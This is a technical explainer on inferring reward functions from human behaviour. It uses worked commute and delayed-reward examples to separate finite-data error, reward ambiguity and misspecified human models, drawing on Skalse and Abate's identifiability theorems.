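# Wrong models of human behaviour versus ambiguous rewards in reward learning

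## What does inferring a reward from behaviour involve?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their actions or choices. It represents what the person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step according to how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early treatment, assumed that the behaviour was optimal and gave two purposes for IRL, which were to acquire a skill from someone who has it and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The inferred reward can be wrong because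 there are few observations, because several rewards fit them equally well, or because the learner has a wrong model of how people act on their goals.

Researchers infer rewards from behaviour because rewards are often hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off several aims and would struggle to state how much weight each one gets. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that the reward function is far from trivial even for a much smaller task, such as a robot fitting a peg into a hole using camera images.

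The other shortcut is to skip the reward and copy the behaviour. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, show where this fails, using a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's example routes. A robot that has memorised "turn right here" has no instruction to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. Small copying errors also accumulate, because each one can take the robot off the demonstrated routes, where further errors are more likely. A robot that has instead learned the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the examples.

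An inferred reward may also let a program do better than the person it learned from. If the learner can tell what a clumsy demonstrator was trying to do, it can try to do that well. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) makes this argument, but adds that standard IRL usually fails to improve on the demonstrator because it looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, and so reproduces their flaws. The paper's method instead looks for a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations from worse to better. A theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) guarantees an improvement if the demonstrator is far enough from optimal, the error in the learned reward is small enough, and the learner ends up visiting roughly the situations that an optimal agent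 would visit.

### A commute as a decision problem

Suppose a driver crosses a city every morning. The *state* is the driver's situation at a given moment, such as the junction they have reached and the traffic there. An *action* is something they can do in that state, such as joining the motorway. The *transition function* gives the probabilities of what happens next after each action, since a road may be clear or jammed. The reward function scores each step; for a driver who cares only about time, it could be minus one for every minute on the road. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Together with a starting point, these make up a Markov decision process.

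A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of one journey is its discounted total reward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. The *expected return* of a policy is the average return over all the ways the journey might go. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the driver faces one choice, at the first junction. The motorway takes 5 minutes for the first stretch, then 10 minutes if it is clear (probability 0.8) or 30 if it is jammed (probability 0.2), an average of 14. Its expected return is −5 + 0.9 × (−14) = −17.6. The side streets take 7 minutes and then always 14, for a return of −7 + 0.9 × (−14) = −19.6. A driver who knows these figures and wants only to save time takes the motorway.

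### From choices back to a reward

Inferring a reward reverses this problem. A learner watches the driver for 100 mornings and records the motorway 27 times and the side streets 73 times. It knows the roads and the travel times, but not how much the driver dislikes motorways. It has to estimate this dislike, *w*, which is the penalty in minutes that the driver feels on joining a motorway.

The counts alone do not determine *w*. The driver may hate motorways, overestimate the jams, or be half asleep and follow the car in front. To infer *w* from choices, the learner needs a *human model*: an assumed rule by which a person's reward function produces their behaviour. (Papers also call this a "behavioural model" or "planner".) *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes IRL as inverting a model of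 the expert's planning. Most IRL algorithms use one of three human models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

The simplest assumption is perfect optimality, which means that people always take the actions with the highest expected return. Each choice then implies an inequality, because the option taken must be at least as good as every alternative. A perfectly optimal driver who uses both routes must find them equally good, so the learner concludes that *w* is exactly 2. Skalse and Abate say this assumption is often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability. A single mistake can also rule out the true reward. If a driver who doesn't dislike motorways misses the slip road once, the route taken that morning has probability zero under the driver's true reward.

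Boltzmann rationality leaves room for slips. Better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones, but every action has some chance:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the sum is over all actions b available to the person, and β sets how consistently they choose the better ones. The function that turns values into probabilities in this way is called the softmax. For a driver with *w* = 0, the two values are −17.6 and −19.6. With β = 1, the driver takes the motorway with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The probability is 55% with β = 0.1 and above 99.9% with β = 5. As β grows without bound, the model approaches perfect optimality.

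When the formula is applied to the 100 mornings with β = 1, the driver takes the motorway 27% of the time if *w* is about 3. With β = 0.5, *w* has to be about 4 to give the same percentage. The dislike of motorways inferred from the same records therefore depends on the human model. It is two minutes under the earlier model, and about three or four minutes under this one, depending on β.

Convenience is surely one reason for using the formula, but there are others. Psychologists and economists had long used it to describe human choice, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for good enough. If all we know is that someone's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the distribution over choices that adds the fewest further assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the smaller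 β. This supports using the formula when we don't know how a person errs. The argument doesn't cover a person who errs in a particular direction, such as our driver if they always overestimate the jams.

The third standard model, maximum causal entropy, comes from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). In this model, people maximise expected return plus a bonus for randomness in their choices at each step. It resembles Boltzmann rationality, except that people allow for their own later randomness, much as a traveller who tends to miss connections might book a direct train even though a route with changes is slightly faster.

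### Fitting the reward

Given a human model, a learner can score any candidate reward by calculating how probable the observed behaviour would be if that reward were the true one. Maximum-likelihood methods keep the candidate with the highest score. Gleave and Toyer set out the procedure for maximum causal entropy. In the commute example, the driver makes only one decision and the model coincides with Boltzmann rationality. The learner starts from a guess, say *w* = 0, and computes the policy that the human model predicts for it, which with β = 1 means taking the motorway on 88 mornings in 100. Theriver's record shows only 27, so the learner raises the penalty a little. It repeats these steps until the prediction matches the record, near *w* = 3. When the reward has many features (minutes, stop signs, motorway stretches), the learner adjusts all their weights at once, raising the weight of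 whatever the person does more of than predicted.

Bayesian methods keep every candidate and attach a probability to each. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, a distribution over reward functions that expresses what the learner believes before it sees any behaviour, and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

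The human model supplies the first factor on the right, for which they used a Boltzmann-type formula. They also assumed that the person follows one unchanging policy, so each observed choice counts as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the learner considers only two values for our driver's *w*, 0 and 3, and gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, a driver takes the side streets 12% of the time if *w* = 0 and 73% of the time if *w* = 3. After the learner sees the driver take the side streets one morning, the probability of *w* = 3 rises to 86%. After a second such morning, it reaches 97%.

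The prior can also include outside knowledge. If most states in a problem probably carry no reward, as in a maze with one exit, the learner can start from a prior that favours rewards near zero. However, Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation because it has to evaluate a great many candidate rewards, each with its own planning problem. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. By then, methods built on maximum causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movement. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to large populations of interacting agents.

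Either method can learn from behaviour other than full demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of data as choices from a set of options and apply the Boltzmann formula to each. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all the courses of action they could have shown. In a comparison, they choose between two options they are given. Developers commonly use such comparisons to train reward models for language models. In a correction, a person pushes a robot's arm off its path, and the options are all the pushes they could have given. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, since the person could have let it continue. So does a row of shoes by the door, since someone made the effort to line them up.

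When the data are comparisons, the learner knows the options because it presented them. For most other data it has to guess what the person was choosing among, so the assumed set of options is part of the human model, just as β is. Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. If our driver has never heard of the motorway, for example, the learner can infer nothing about *w* from 73 mornings in the side streets.

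### Imitating a person and finding out what they want

How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. Suppose we want a program that drives the commute as well as the driver does, by the driver's own standards. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can get close to this even if it "may never recover the expert's reward function". Their argument applies when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, here minutes on the road and motorway journeys. A program that matches the driver's average minutes and joins the motorway as often earns the same expected return whatever the weights are, so the learner does not need to identify *w*. The match does not have to be exact. Gammelli and colleagues state that if the discounted feature totals of the program and the driver differ by at most ε, and the weight vector has length at most 1, their expected returns differ by at most ε.

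Finding out what the driver wants is a different task, and it requires knowing the value of *w*. If the city improves the motorway until it is three minutes faster than the side streets, an automated car using *w* = 2 will take the motorway, while one using *w* = 4 will keep to the side streets. At most one of them is doing what its owner would like, and matching the owner's old habits doesn't show which. Rewards are attractive because a learner can use them in new situations and can become more skilled than the demonstrator, and both advantages depend on finding out what the demonstrator wants. To outdo the driver, a learner must distinguish the choices that reflected the driver's preferences from those that were slips.

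Imitating someone and understanding what they want can require the same computation. Ramachandran and Amir treat the two tasks separately and find that both come down to the mean of the Bayesian posterior over rewards. This mean is the estimate of the reward with the smallest expected squared error, and the policy that is optimal for it also has the smallest expected loss. But the tasks have different standards of success. Skalse and Abate write that matching the demonstrator's true intentions is not fundamentally important for imitation but is crucial for understanding what someone wants. The match need not be exact, however. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward that differs from the real one but has the same optimal policies is good enough for computing an optimal policy.

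Success at imitation is also much easier to check. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, note that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals accurately but is less helpful for inferring unobserved variables correctly. A developer can test an imitator on mornings left out of its training, but can't check an inferred *w* this way because no morning's record contains it. A learner that settled on *w* = 3 with β = 1 predicts the same 27 motorway journeys in 100 as one that settled on *w* = 4 with β = 0.5.

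## What are the three sources of error in an inferred reward?

At the end of the commute example, two learners disagree about how much the driver dislikes motorways, although both predict the driver's choices equally well. More mornings of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. To separate this kind of error from the ordinary effect of having few observations, Skalse and Abate describe reward learning with two functions. Let R\* be the person's true reward function. The function g is the process that turns a reward into behaviour, so the learner observes g(R\*). The function f is the learner's human model of that process. With enough data, the learner settles on a reward R_H whose predicted behaviour matches what it observes:

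f(R_H) = g(R\*)

R_H is the *limit reward*, which the learner approaches as data grow without bound. In the commute example, g(R\*) is how often the driver actually takes the motorway, and R_H contains the value of *w* for which the human model predicts that frequency.

The equation assumes unlimited data, but R_H can still differ from R\* for two reasons. One is *ambiguity*, or partial identifiability, in which f maps several rewards to the same behaviour and R_H could be any of them. This can happen even when f and g are the same function. The other is *misspecification*, where f differs from g. The learner then solves the equation with the wrong function and may get a single, precise answer that is wrong. A real learner has only a sample and must estimate g(R\*), which adds a third source of error, *finite-data error*, that shrinks as observations accumulate.

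Skalse and Abate define ambiguity precisely by sorting all possible rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group if f gives the same behaviour for both. A learner can find the right group but can't tell which reward in it is the true one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards give the data the same distribution, no method that uses only those data can tell them apart.

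### One choice, observed many times

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of x after three steps. The true value of x is 4. The person has a discount factor of 0.5, so the later reward is worth 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5 to them when they choose. They are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so they choose "later" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 0.5)), or 37.8%.

An assistant will use the inferred reward to choose on the person's behalf, with a discount factor of 0.9. This assumes that the person's steep discounting is a flaw in how they act on their goals rather than one of the goals. Someone who regards this impatience as a real preference would have the assistant use 0.5 instead. With the true reward, the assistant would pick "later", which is worth 0.9³ × 4 = 2.92, while the other option is worth 1.

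Start with a learner that has the correct human model and knows everything except x. If the person chooses "later" in a fraction p of n choices, the learner's estimate is

x = (1 + log(p / (1 − p))) / γ³

where γ is the discount factor it assumes and log is the natural logarithm. The estimate is 4 when p is 37.8%, but in a sample of 100 choices p typically misses that figure by about 5 percentage points. The usual measure of the resulting error is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would settle on. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, derives it from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the parameter. For this choice, the formula becomes

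standard error of x = 1 / (γ³ √(n p (1 − p)))

This is about 1.65 for 100 choices and 0.17 for 10,000. In about 7% of samples of 100 choices, the person happens to choose "later" 30 times or fewer, so the estimate of x falls below 1.37 and the assistant wrongly picks "now". With 10,000 choices, this practically never happens.

Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the person's discount factor is 0.9. To explain why the person chooses "later" 37.8% of the time, it needs 0.9³ × x = 0.5, which gives x = 0.69. It has mistaken impatience for a lack of interest in the later reward. It still fits the data perfectly, because it predicts the same 37.8% as the correct model. The assistant then values "later" at 0.5 and picks "now".

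The wrong model also has smaller standard errors, 0.28 for 100 choices and 0.03 for 10,000, because the formula divides by 0.9³ instead of 0.5³. With 100 choices, the learner's 95% confidence interval for x runs from about 0.13 to 1.24, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.63 to 0.74. More data make the learner more confident in a wrong value and remove its small chance of getting the decision right by luck. With 100 choices, this happens in fewer than 1% of samples, when the person chooses "later" more than half the time and so pushes the estimate high enough for the assistant to pick "later".

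The reward can be ambiguous even with the correct discount factor of 0.5 if the learner doesn't know the immediate reward, a, either. The probability of choosing "later" depends only on the difference 0.125x − a, which the data show to be −0.5, so every pair (a, x) with x = 8a − 4 fits equally well. The true pair is (1, 4), but (2, 12) and (0, −4) also fit. In the last pair, the later outcome is something the person wants to avoid.

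All three pairs imply that "now" is better by 0.5 for someone with a discount factor of 0.5. A program that only has to predict this person, or choose as they do, can use any of them. At 0.9, the pairs disagree:

| Immediate and later reward | Value of "now" | Value of "later" at discount 0.9 | Assistant picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 1 | 2.92 | later |
| (2, 12) | 2 | 8.75 | later |
| (0, −4) | 0 | −2.92 | now |

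A million more choices of the same kind would leave the learner with the same set of pairs. Economists often get a single answer by fixing the reward of one action, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this method and shows when the choice of fixed reward matters for the maximum-entropy model. As long as the transition function and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits exactly gives the same differences in value between policies. If either changes, as the discount factor does here, the answer can depend on which reward the researcher fixed. Fixing a at 1 in our example gives the right answer only because 1 is the true value. Skalse and Abate describe the full set of indistinguishable rewards for each standard human model.

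### Where a learner with a wrong model ends up

The wrong discount factor reproduced the person's behaviour exactly, but a wrong model often can't, and then no reward satisfies f(R_H) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate set such cases aside by requiring that f can produce any behaviour that g can. Without details of the algorithm, they have no way to say what a learner does with data its model rules out. For learners that use likelihoods, statisticians do have an answer. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under general conditions the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit. The limit is the parameter whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

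D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and Q(y) is the probability under the model. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. (This is the trouble that perfect optimality has with a driver who misses a slip road.)

As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of an observation approaches Σ_y P(y) log Q(y), which equals a constant minus D(P ‖ Q). Maximizing the likelihood therefore minimizes the divergence, even if no candidate is true.

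Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates on a set of parameters, which he called the asymptotic carrier, as data accumulate. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), which applies the theorem to economic learning, identifies these as the parameters with the smallest divergence. The set may contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, report that if there is only one such point, Bayesian and maximum-likelihood learners both converge to it. So keeping a probability for every candidate reward does not protect a learner from a wrong human model. The prior offers little protection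 either, because in the limit its only effect is to determine which rewards are allowed.

Suppose we change the example so that the learner knows the immediate reward is 1 but still wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Half of the choices it observes involve a three-step delay, as before, and half a one-step delay. The person chooses "later" 38% of the time with the long delay and 73% with the short one. No value of x explains both figures at a discount factor of 0.9. The best fit, x = 1.57, predicts 54% and 60%, with an average divergence of about 0.04. The true value, x = 4, predicts 87% and 93%, with an average divergence of about 0.43. The learner therefore rejects the true reward because, combined with the wrong discount factor, it fits the data about ten times worse.

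The limit reward also depends on which situations the learner observed. It would be 0.69 with only long delays and 2.22 with only short ones, whereas with the correct discount factor it is 4 for any mixture of delays. The mixture can also change the assistant's decision. At x = 1.57, the assistant correctly picks "later", though its estimate of the reward is still far too low.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested the prediction for rewards learned from comparisons. The usual human model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula applied to two options. The experiment used artificial choice probabilities that no reward could produce under this model, but whose closest Bradley–Terry fit was a known reward. As the sample grew, the learned reward approached that known reward, just as it did in a control where the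 model was correct. In the control, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from about 7 percentage points with 128 comparisons to under 3 with 131,072. With the wrong model, the error started at about 10 points and remained larger than in the control.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the limit the "pseudo-true parameter" and warns that it can be dangerous if the researcher wanted to know something else. This warning applies to a researcher who is trying to find out what a person wants.

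A wrong model can also distort the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that fixes the variance of the data at 1. Its Bayesian interval has the same width however spread out the data really are, so a 95% interval may contain the limit almost always or almost never. Geyer describes a correction, the "sandwich" estimator, which calculates the spread without assuming that the model is correct. This corrects only the width of the interval around the limit. For the learner that observes only long delays, the interval was already the right width, because the model predicted the choice probabilities exactly, but it was in the wrong place.

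### Telling the errors apart

Finite-data error is the easiest to recognise. The standard error measures it, and a researcher can also split the data in half and compare the two estimates.

A researcher can look for ambiguity before collecting any data, because it depends only on the human model and the situations observed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the predicted policy changes when the reward changes in each possible direction. If the policy doesn't change in response to one of these directions, no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal that part of the reward. In our example, one such direction is to raise the immediate reward by 1 and the later reward by 8.

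Observing the person in another environment helps. With a delay of one step, a person would choose "later" 73% of the time with rewards (1, 4), 98% with (2, 12) and 12% with (0, −4), so a few dozen choices would be enough to distinguish the three pairs. Villin and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in simulation, with environments of 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new environments. In the worst new environment, a learner that had watched the expert in only one environment lost 0.18 units of value, while a learner that chose where to watch next from a varied set of ten lost 0.03.

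Misspecification is harder to detect. The obvious sign is a poor fit, and White developed several tests for misspecification. Some of them compare two ways of calculating the Fisher information, from the variance of the log-likelihood's slope and from its average curvature. The two results agree if the model is correct, so a clear difference shows that the model is wrong.

A reward can be well defined and fit a person's behaviour exactly without being the one the person acts on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy exactly, provided the policy gives every action some chance. One reward that always works is the logarithm of each action's probability. The model would therefore also find a perfectly fitting reward for a driver who simply follows the car in front.

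A researcher can expose a wrong model by requiring one reward to explain behaviour in several situations. Suppose again that the learner knows the immediate reward, assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and observes 100 choices at each delay. The long delay gives an estimate of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.28, and the short delay gives 2.22 with a standard error of 0.25. The estimates are about four standard errors apart, so something in the model must be wrong.

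But this test fails if the learner must also infer the immediate reward. It can then fit the choices at both delays exactly with the wrong discount factor, by inferring an immediate reward of 6.89 and a later reward of 8.77. Only a third delay would reveal the mistake, and the difference would be hard to detect. With a delay of two steps, the learner predicts that the person will choose "later" 55% of the time, while the actual rate is 50%. A learner with more freedom to adjust the reward can more easily fit the choices despite a mistake in its human model.

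Researchers therefore disagree about whether to study the two problems separately. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, call identifiability "orthogonal" to their subject and assume that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Under their definition, a human model is robust to a mistake only if *every* reward a learner could infer with it from the resulting behaviour is close enough to the true one. This definition seems safer for anyone who intends to use the reward, because a learner cannot determine which of the fitting rewards it has found.

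It is still possible to separate the errors in a single formula. Zolnouri (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, separates the error from having few comparisons from the error caused by a wrong model of the environment. Villin and colleagues have a bound that includes all three errors. It applies to a learner that uses its inferred reward in a new environment, once it has seen enough demonstrations to have a rough estimate. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the value it loses is at most

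C/N + ε + U

N is the number of demonstrations, and C grows with the number of reward parameters that the observed environments can reveal. The second term, ε, is how much value the expert's behaviour loses under the true reward, and adding demonstrations does not remove it. U measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals, so only a different set of environments can reduce U.

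The term for misspecification covers only mild cases, in which the expert acts as if pursuing the same reward in every environment and that reward is close to the true one. A wrong β can meet this condition because it only rescales the reward, and ε then grows at most with the square of the relative error in β. Our impatient person does not meet it, because with the immediate reward fixed at 1, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 needs a different x for each delay.

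The table lists what reduces each error and how a researcher can detect it.

| Error | What shrinks it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-data error | More observations of the same kind | Large standard errors; estimates that vary from sample to sample |
| Ambiguity | Observations in different situations; outside knowledge of part of the reward | Changes to the reward that leave the predicted behaviour the same, which a researcher can look for before collecting data |
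| Misspecification | A more accurate human model | Poor predictions, or different rewards from different situations; a good fit does not rule it out |

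## How much of the reward stays unknown when the human model is correct?

In the now-or-later example, a learner with the right human model still could not choose between several pairs of rewards, and those rewards would not all lead an assistant with a different discount factor to act the same way. To see how much harm this ambiguity can do, we need to know every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour. Skalse and Abate identified these rewards for the three standard human models, assuming a correct model and unlimited data. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, all of the ambiguity comes from two ways of changing a reward without changing what the person does.

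### Changes that leave behaviour the same

*Potential shaping* moves reward earlier or later in time. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called the potential of that state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that comes next. The person receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state and pays back Φ(s′) one step later. At the moment of entering, that later payment is worth exactly γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. The return of every journey from a given starting state changes by the same amount, and the comparison between policies stays as it was.

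Suppose a person is at home or in the park at each step, and can stay or go to the other place. Their discount factor is 0.9. They like the park, so their true reward is 1 for each step that ends there and 0 otherwise. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions, in which home has potential 0 and the park has potential 10 or 1,000.

| Step | True reward | Park potential 10 | Park potential 1,000 |
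|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to park | 1 | 10 | 901 |
| Park to park | 1 | 0 | −99 |
| Park to home | 0 | −10 | −1,000 |

With a potential of 10, the person appears to get nothing from being in the park, but to love arriving and hate leaving. With a potential of 1,000, they appear to hate every further step in the park. Yet going to the park and staying there is worth 10 under all three rewards, and the person behaves identically under each. The now-or-later pairs differ in the same way, since raising the immediate reward by 1 and the later one by 8 is potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.5.

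*Next-state redistribution* moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. In a simplified commute, a driver chooses between the motorway and side streets. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2, and its reward is −10 if clear and −30 if jammed, an average of −14. The side streets always give −16. If the driver's choices depend only on averages, a reward of −5 for a clear road and −50 for a jam fits them just as well. So does −17.5 for a clear road and 0 for a jam, which would mean that the driver prefers jams. An outcome that never happens can have any reward without affecting the driver's choices.

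Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is a third change that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. It affects a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour, though, because a larger multiplier makes their choices more consistent. A learner can therefore infer the scale of the reward only if it knows β, but it doesn't need the scale to rank policies.

### What each human model reveals

Skalse and Abate prove (Theorems 45 and 46) that two rewards produce the same behaviour under Boltzmann rationality, or under maximum causal entropy, exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. For Boltzmann rationality, the reason is visible in the formula. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

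Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b) = (1/β) log(P(a | s) / P(b | s))

so behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another in each state. It doesn't reveal the overall level, because adding the same constant to the value of every action in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. These constants, one for each state, are the potentials with their signs reversed. Once we pick them, we can work out the average immediate reward of each action by subtracting the discounted value of what follows. How that average divides among the possible next states remains open, which is the freedom that redistribution describes.

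Most of the reward function stays unknown even when the human model is correct. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 2,000 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Behaviour determines only 80 quantities: four differences between actions in each of the 20 states.

However, the missing information doesn't matter as long as the environment stays the same. Two rewards give the same *policy ordering*, the ranking of all policies from worst to best, exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. A learner with a correct Boltzmann or causal-entropy model therefore recovers the whole policy ordering (Corollary 48). The best policy for any reward that fits is also best for the true reward, and if the learner's planning algorithm finds only the tenth-best policy, that policy is also tenth-best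 for the true reward.

A perfectly optimal person reveals less, because they never take a worse option. A driver who always takes the motorway shows that it is the best route, but not whether the side streets would take two minutes longer or two hours longer. Skalse and Abate show (Theorem 47) that optimal behaviour determines which policies are optimal, but not how the rest are ordered, except in an environment with a single state and two actions. Knowing which policies are optimal is still enough for an assistant that only needs an optimal policy and can find one. Even then, the person has to take every optimal action some of the time. If they always break a tie the same way, the learner can't tell the equally good action they passed over from a worse one.

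When the human model is correct and the environment doesn't change, ambiguity about the reward does no harm under the two noisy models. Under the optimal model, it does no harm if the aim is to find an optimal policy. A person who makes random mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who acts optimally, provided the learner knows exactly how they make those mistakes.

### When the environment changes

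Suppose the assistant in the park example uses a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9. In the shaped rewards, the person still receives 0.9 times the park's potential on entering, but the repayment one step later is now worth 0.91 times the potential. Each step that ends in the park therefore loses 0.01 times the potential. With a potential of 10, such a step is worth 0.9 instead of 1, and the assistant still takes the person to the park. With a potential of 1,000, the step is worth −9. Going to the park and staying there is then worth −100 instead of its true value of about 11, so the assistant keeps the person at home.

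If the discount factor changed only to 0.9001, a potential of 100,000 would have the same effect. A large enough potential reverses the decision however small the change in the discount factor, and the person's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be.

Changes in the transition function work similarly. Suppose jams on the motorway rise from 20% of mornings to 21%. Under the driver's true reward, the motorway now averages −14.2 and is still better than the side streets. But the old records also fit a reward of 186 for a clear road and −814 for a jam. Under that reward the motorway now averages −24, so an assistant using it would switch to the side streets.

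The rewards can be less extreme if the environment changes more. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where someone who steps right lands directly to the right, or diagonally up or down from there, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three landings averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. If every step instead goes where the person intends, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

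Four theorems generalise these examples. If the transition function differs in even one state from the one the learner observed, the inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true reward (Theorem 52). The same is true if the discount factor differs at all, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next (Theorem 54). Both results hold for all three standard models. Theorems 53 and 55 concern the size of the disagreement, measured by the STARC distance, which ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. A small distance guarantees low regret, which is the value lost under the true reward by acting on the inferred one. After either kind of change, rewards that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1. For example, at a discount factor of 0.91, the park reward with a potential of 1,000 ranks all policies in the reverse of their true order.

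The reward stays ambiguous even with a more realistic model of how people discount. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who need not discount by the same factor at every step. Suppose a learner models such a person correctly, and an assistant then plans with an ordinary discount factor γ. For any true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but different optimal policies for the assistant, unless the person weights a reward one step away by exactly γ.

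These results hold for every true reward, and are worst-case only in which of the fitting rewards the learner picks. Behaviour sorts rewards into groups that fit equally well, and every group contains two rewards whose distance from each other is 1, the maximum, or as close to 1 as we like. At least one of those two is therefore about half the maximum distance or more from the true reward, wherever the true reward lies in its group. A rule for choosing among the fitting rewards, such as taking the simplest, does not restore the guarantee, since the true reward could be far from the rule's choice. The theorems show that a badly wrong reward always fits, but not how often a learner would settle on one.

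### The case that ambiguity is the serious obstacle

People infer rewards instead of just copying behaviour because they want a program to cope with new situations, but the guarantee doesn't hold in those situations. An assistant also rarely faces the same transition function as the person it learned from, even on the same task, since a robot arm drops different things from a human hand. The theorems already assume unlimited data from the original environment and a perfect human model, so neither would help. On this argument, the inferred reward would still be reliable only where the person has already shown what to do.

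Simulations by Villin and colleagues suggest that the problem also arises outside proofs. Their simulated expert followed the learner's human model exactly, so misspecification played no part. Yet the learner that had watched the expert in only one environment did worse than a program that merely copied the expert's behaviour, even though an advantage over copying is supposed to justify learning a reward. The learner's worst loss was 0.18, compared with 0.15 for the copying program. When the researchers drew the training environment from a more uneven collection, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20.

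One objection is that the most damaging rewards are bizarre. Hardly anyone gains 186 from a clear road and loses 814 in a jam. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours moderate rewards would give that reward very little weight, and more data would not change this, because rewards that predict the same behaviour keep their relative prior probabilities. I think this is a good reason to doubt that tiny changes in the environment usually cause disasters. But this protection depends on the prior, and damage can occur in the slippery grid without bizarre rewards.

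A stricter version of the objection rules out some rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, next-state redistribution is impossible and Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. If each reward function can reward only a single transition, potential shaping is impossible too, and Theorems 54 and 55 no longer apply. But the true reward must also satisfy the restriction, and few human goals consist of a single transition. Restricting rewards to states and actions is more plausible, but it can leave the same ambiguity. We could score the driver's minutes one step later, when the driver is already on the clear or jammed road. The driver has no choice to make there, so potential shaping can raise the reward of one road and lower that of the other, and we can again learn only the average from behaviour.

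### Watching a person in several environments

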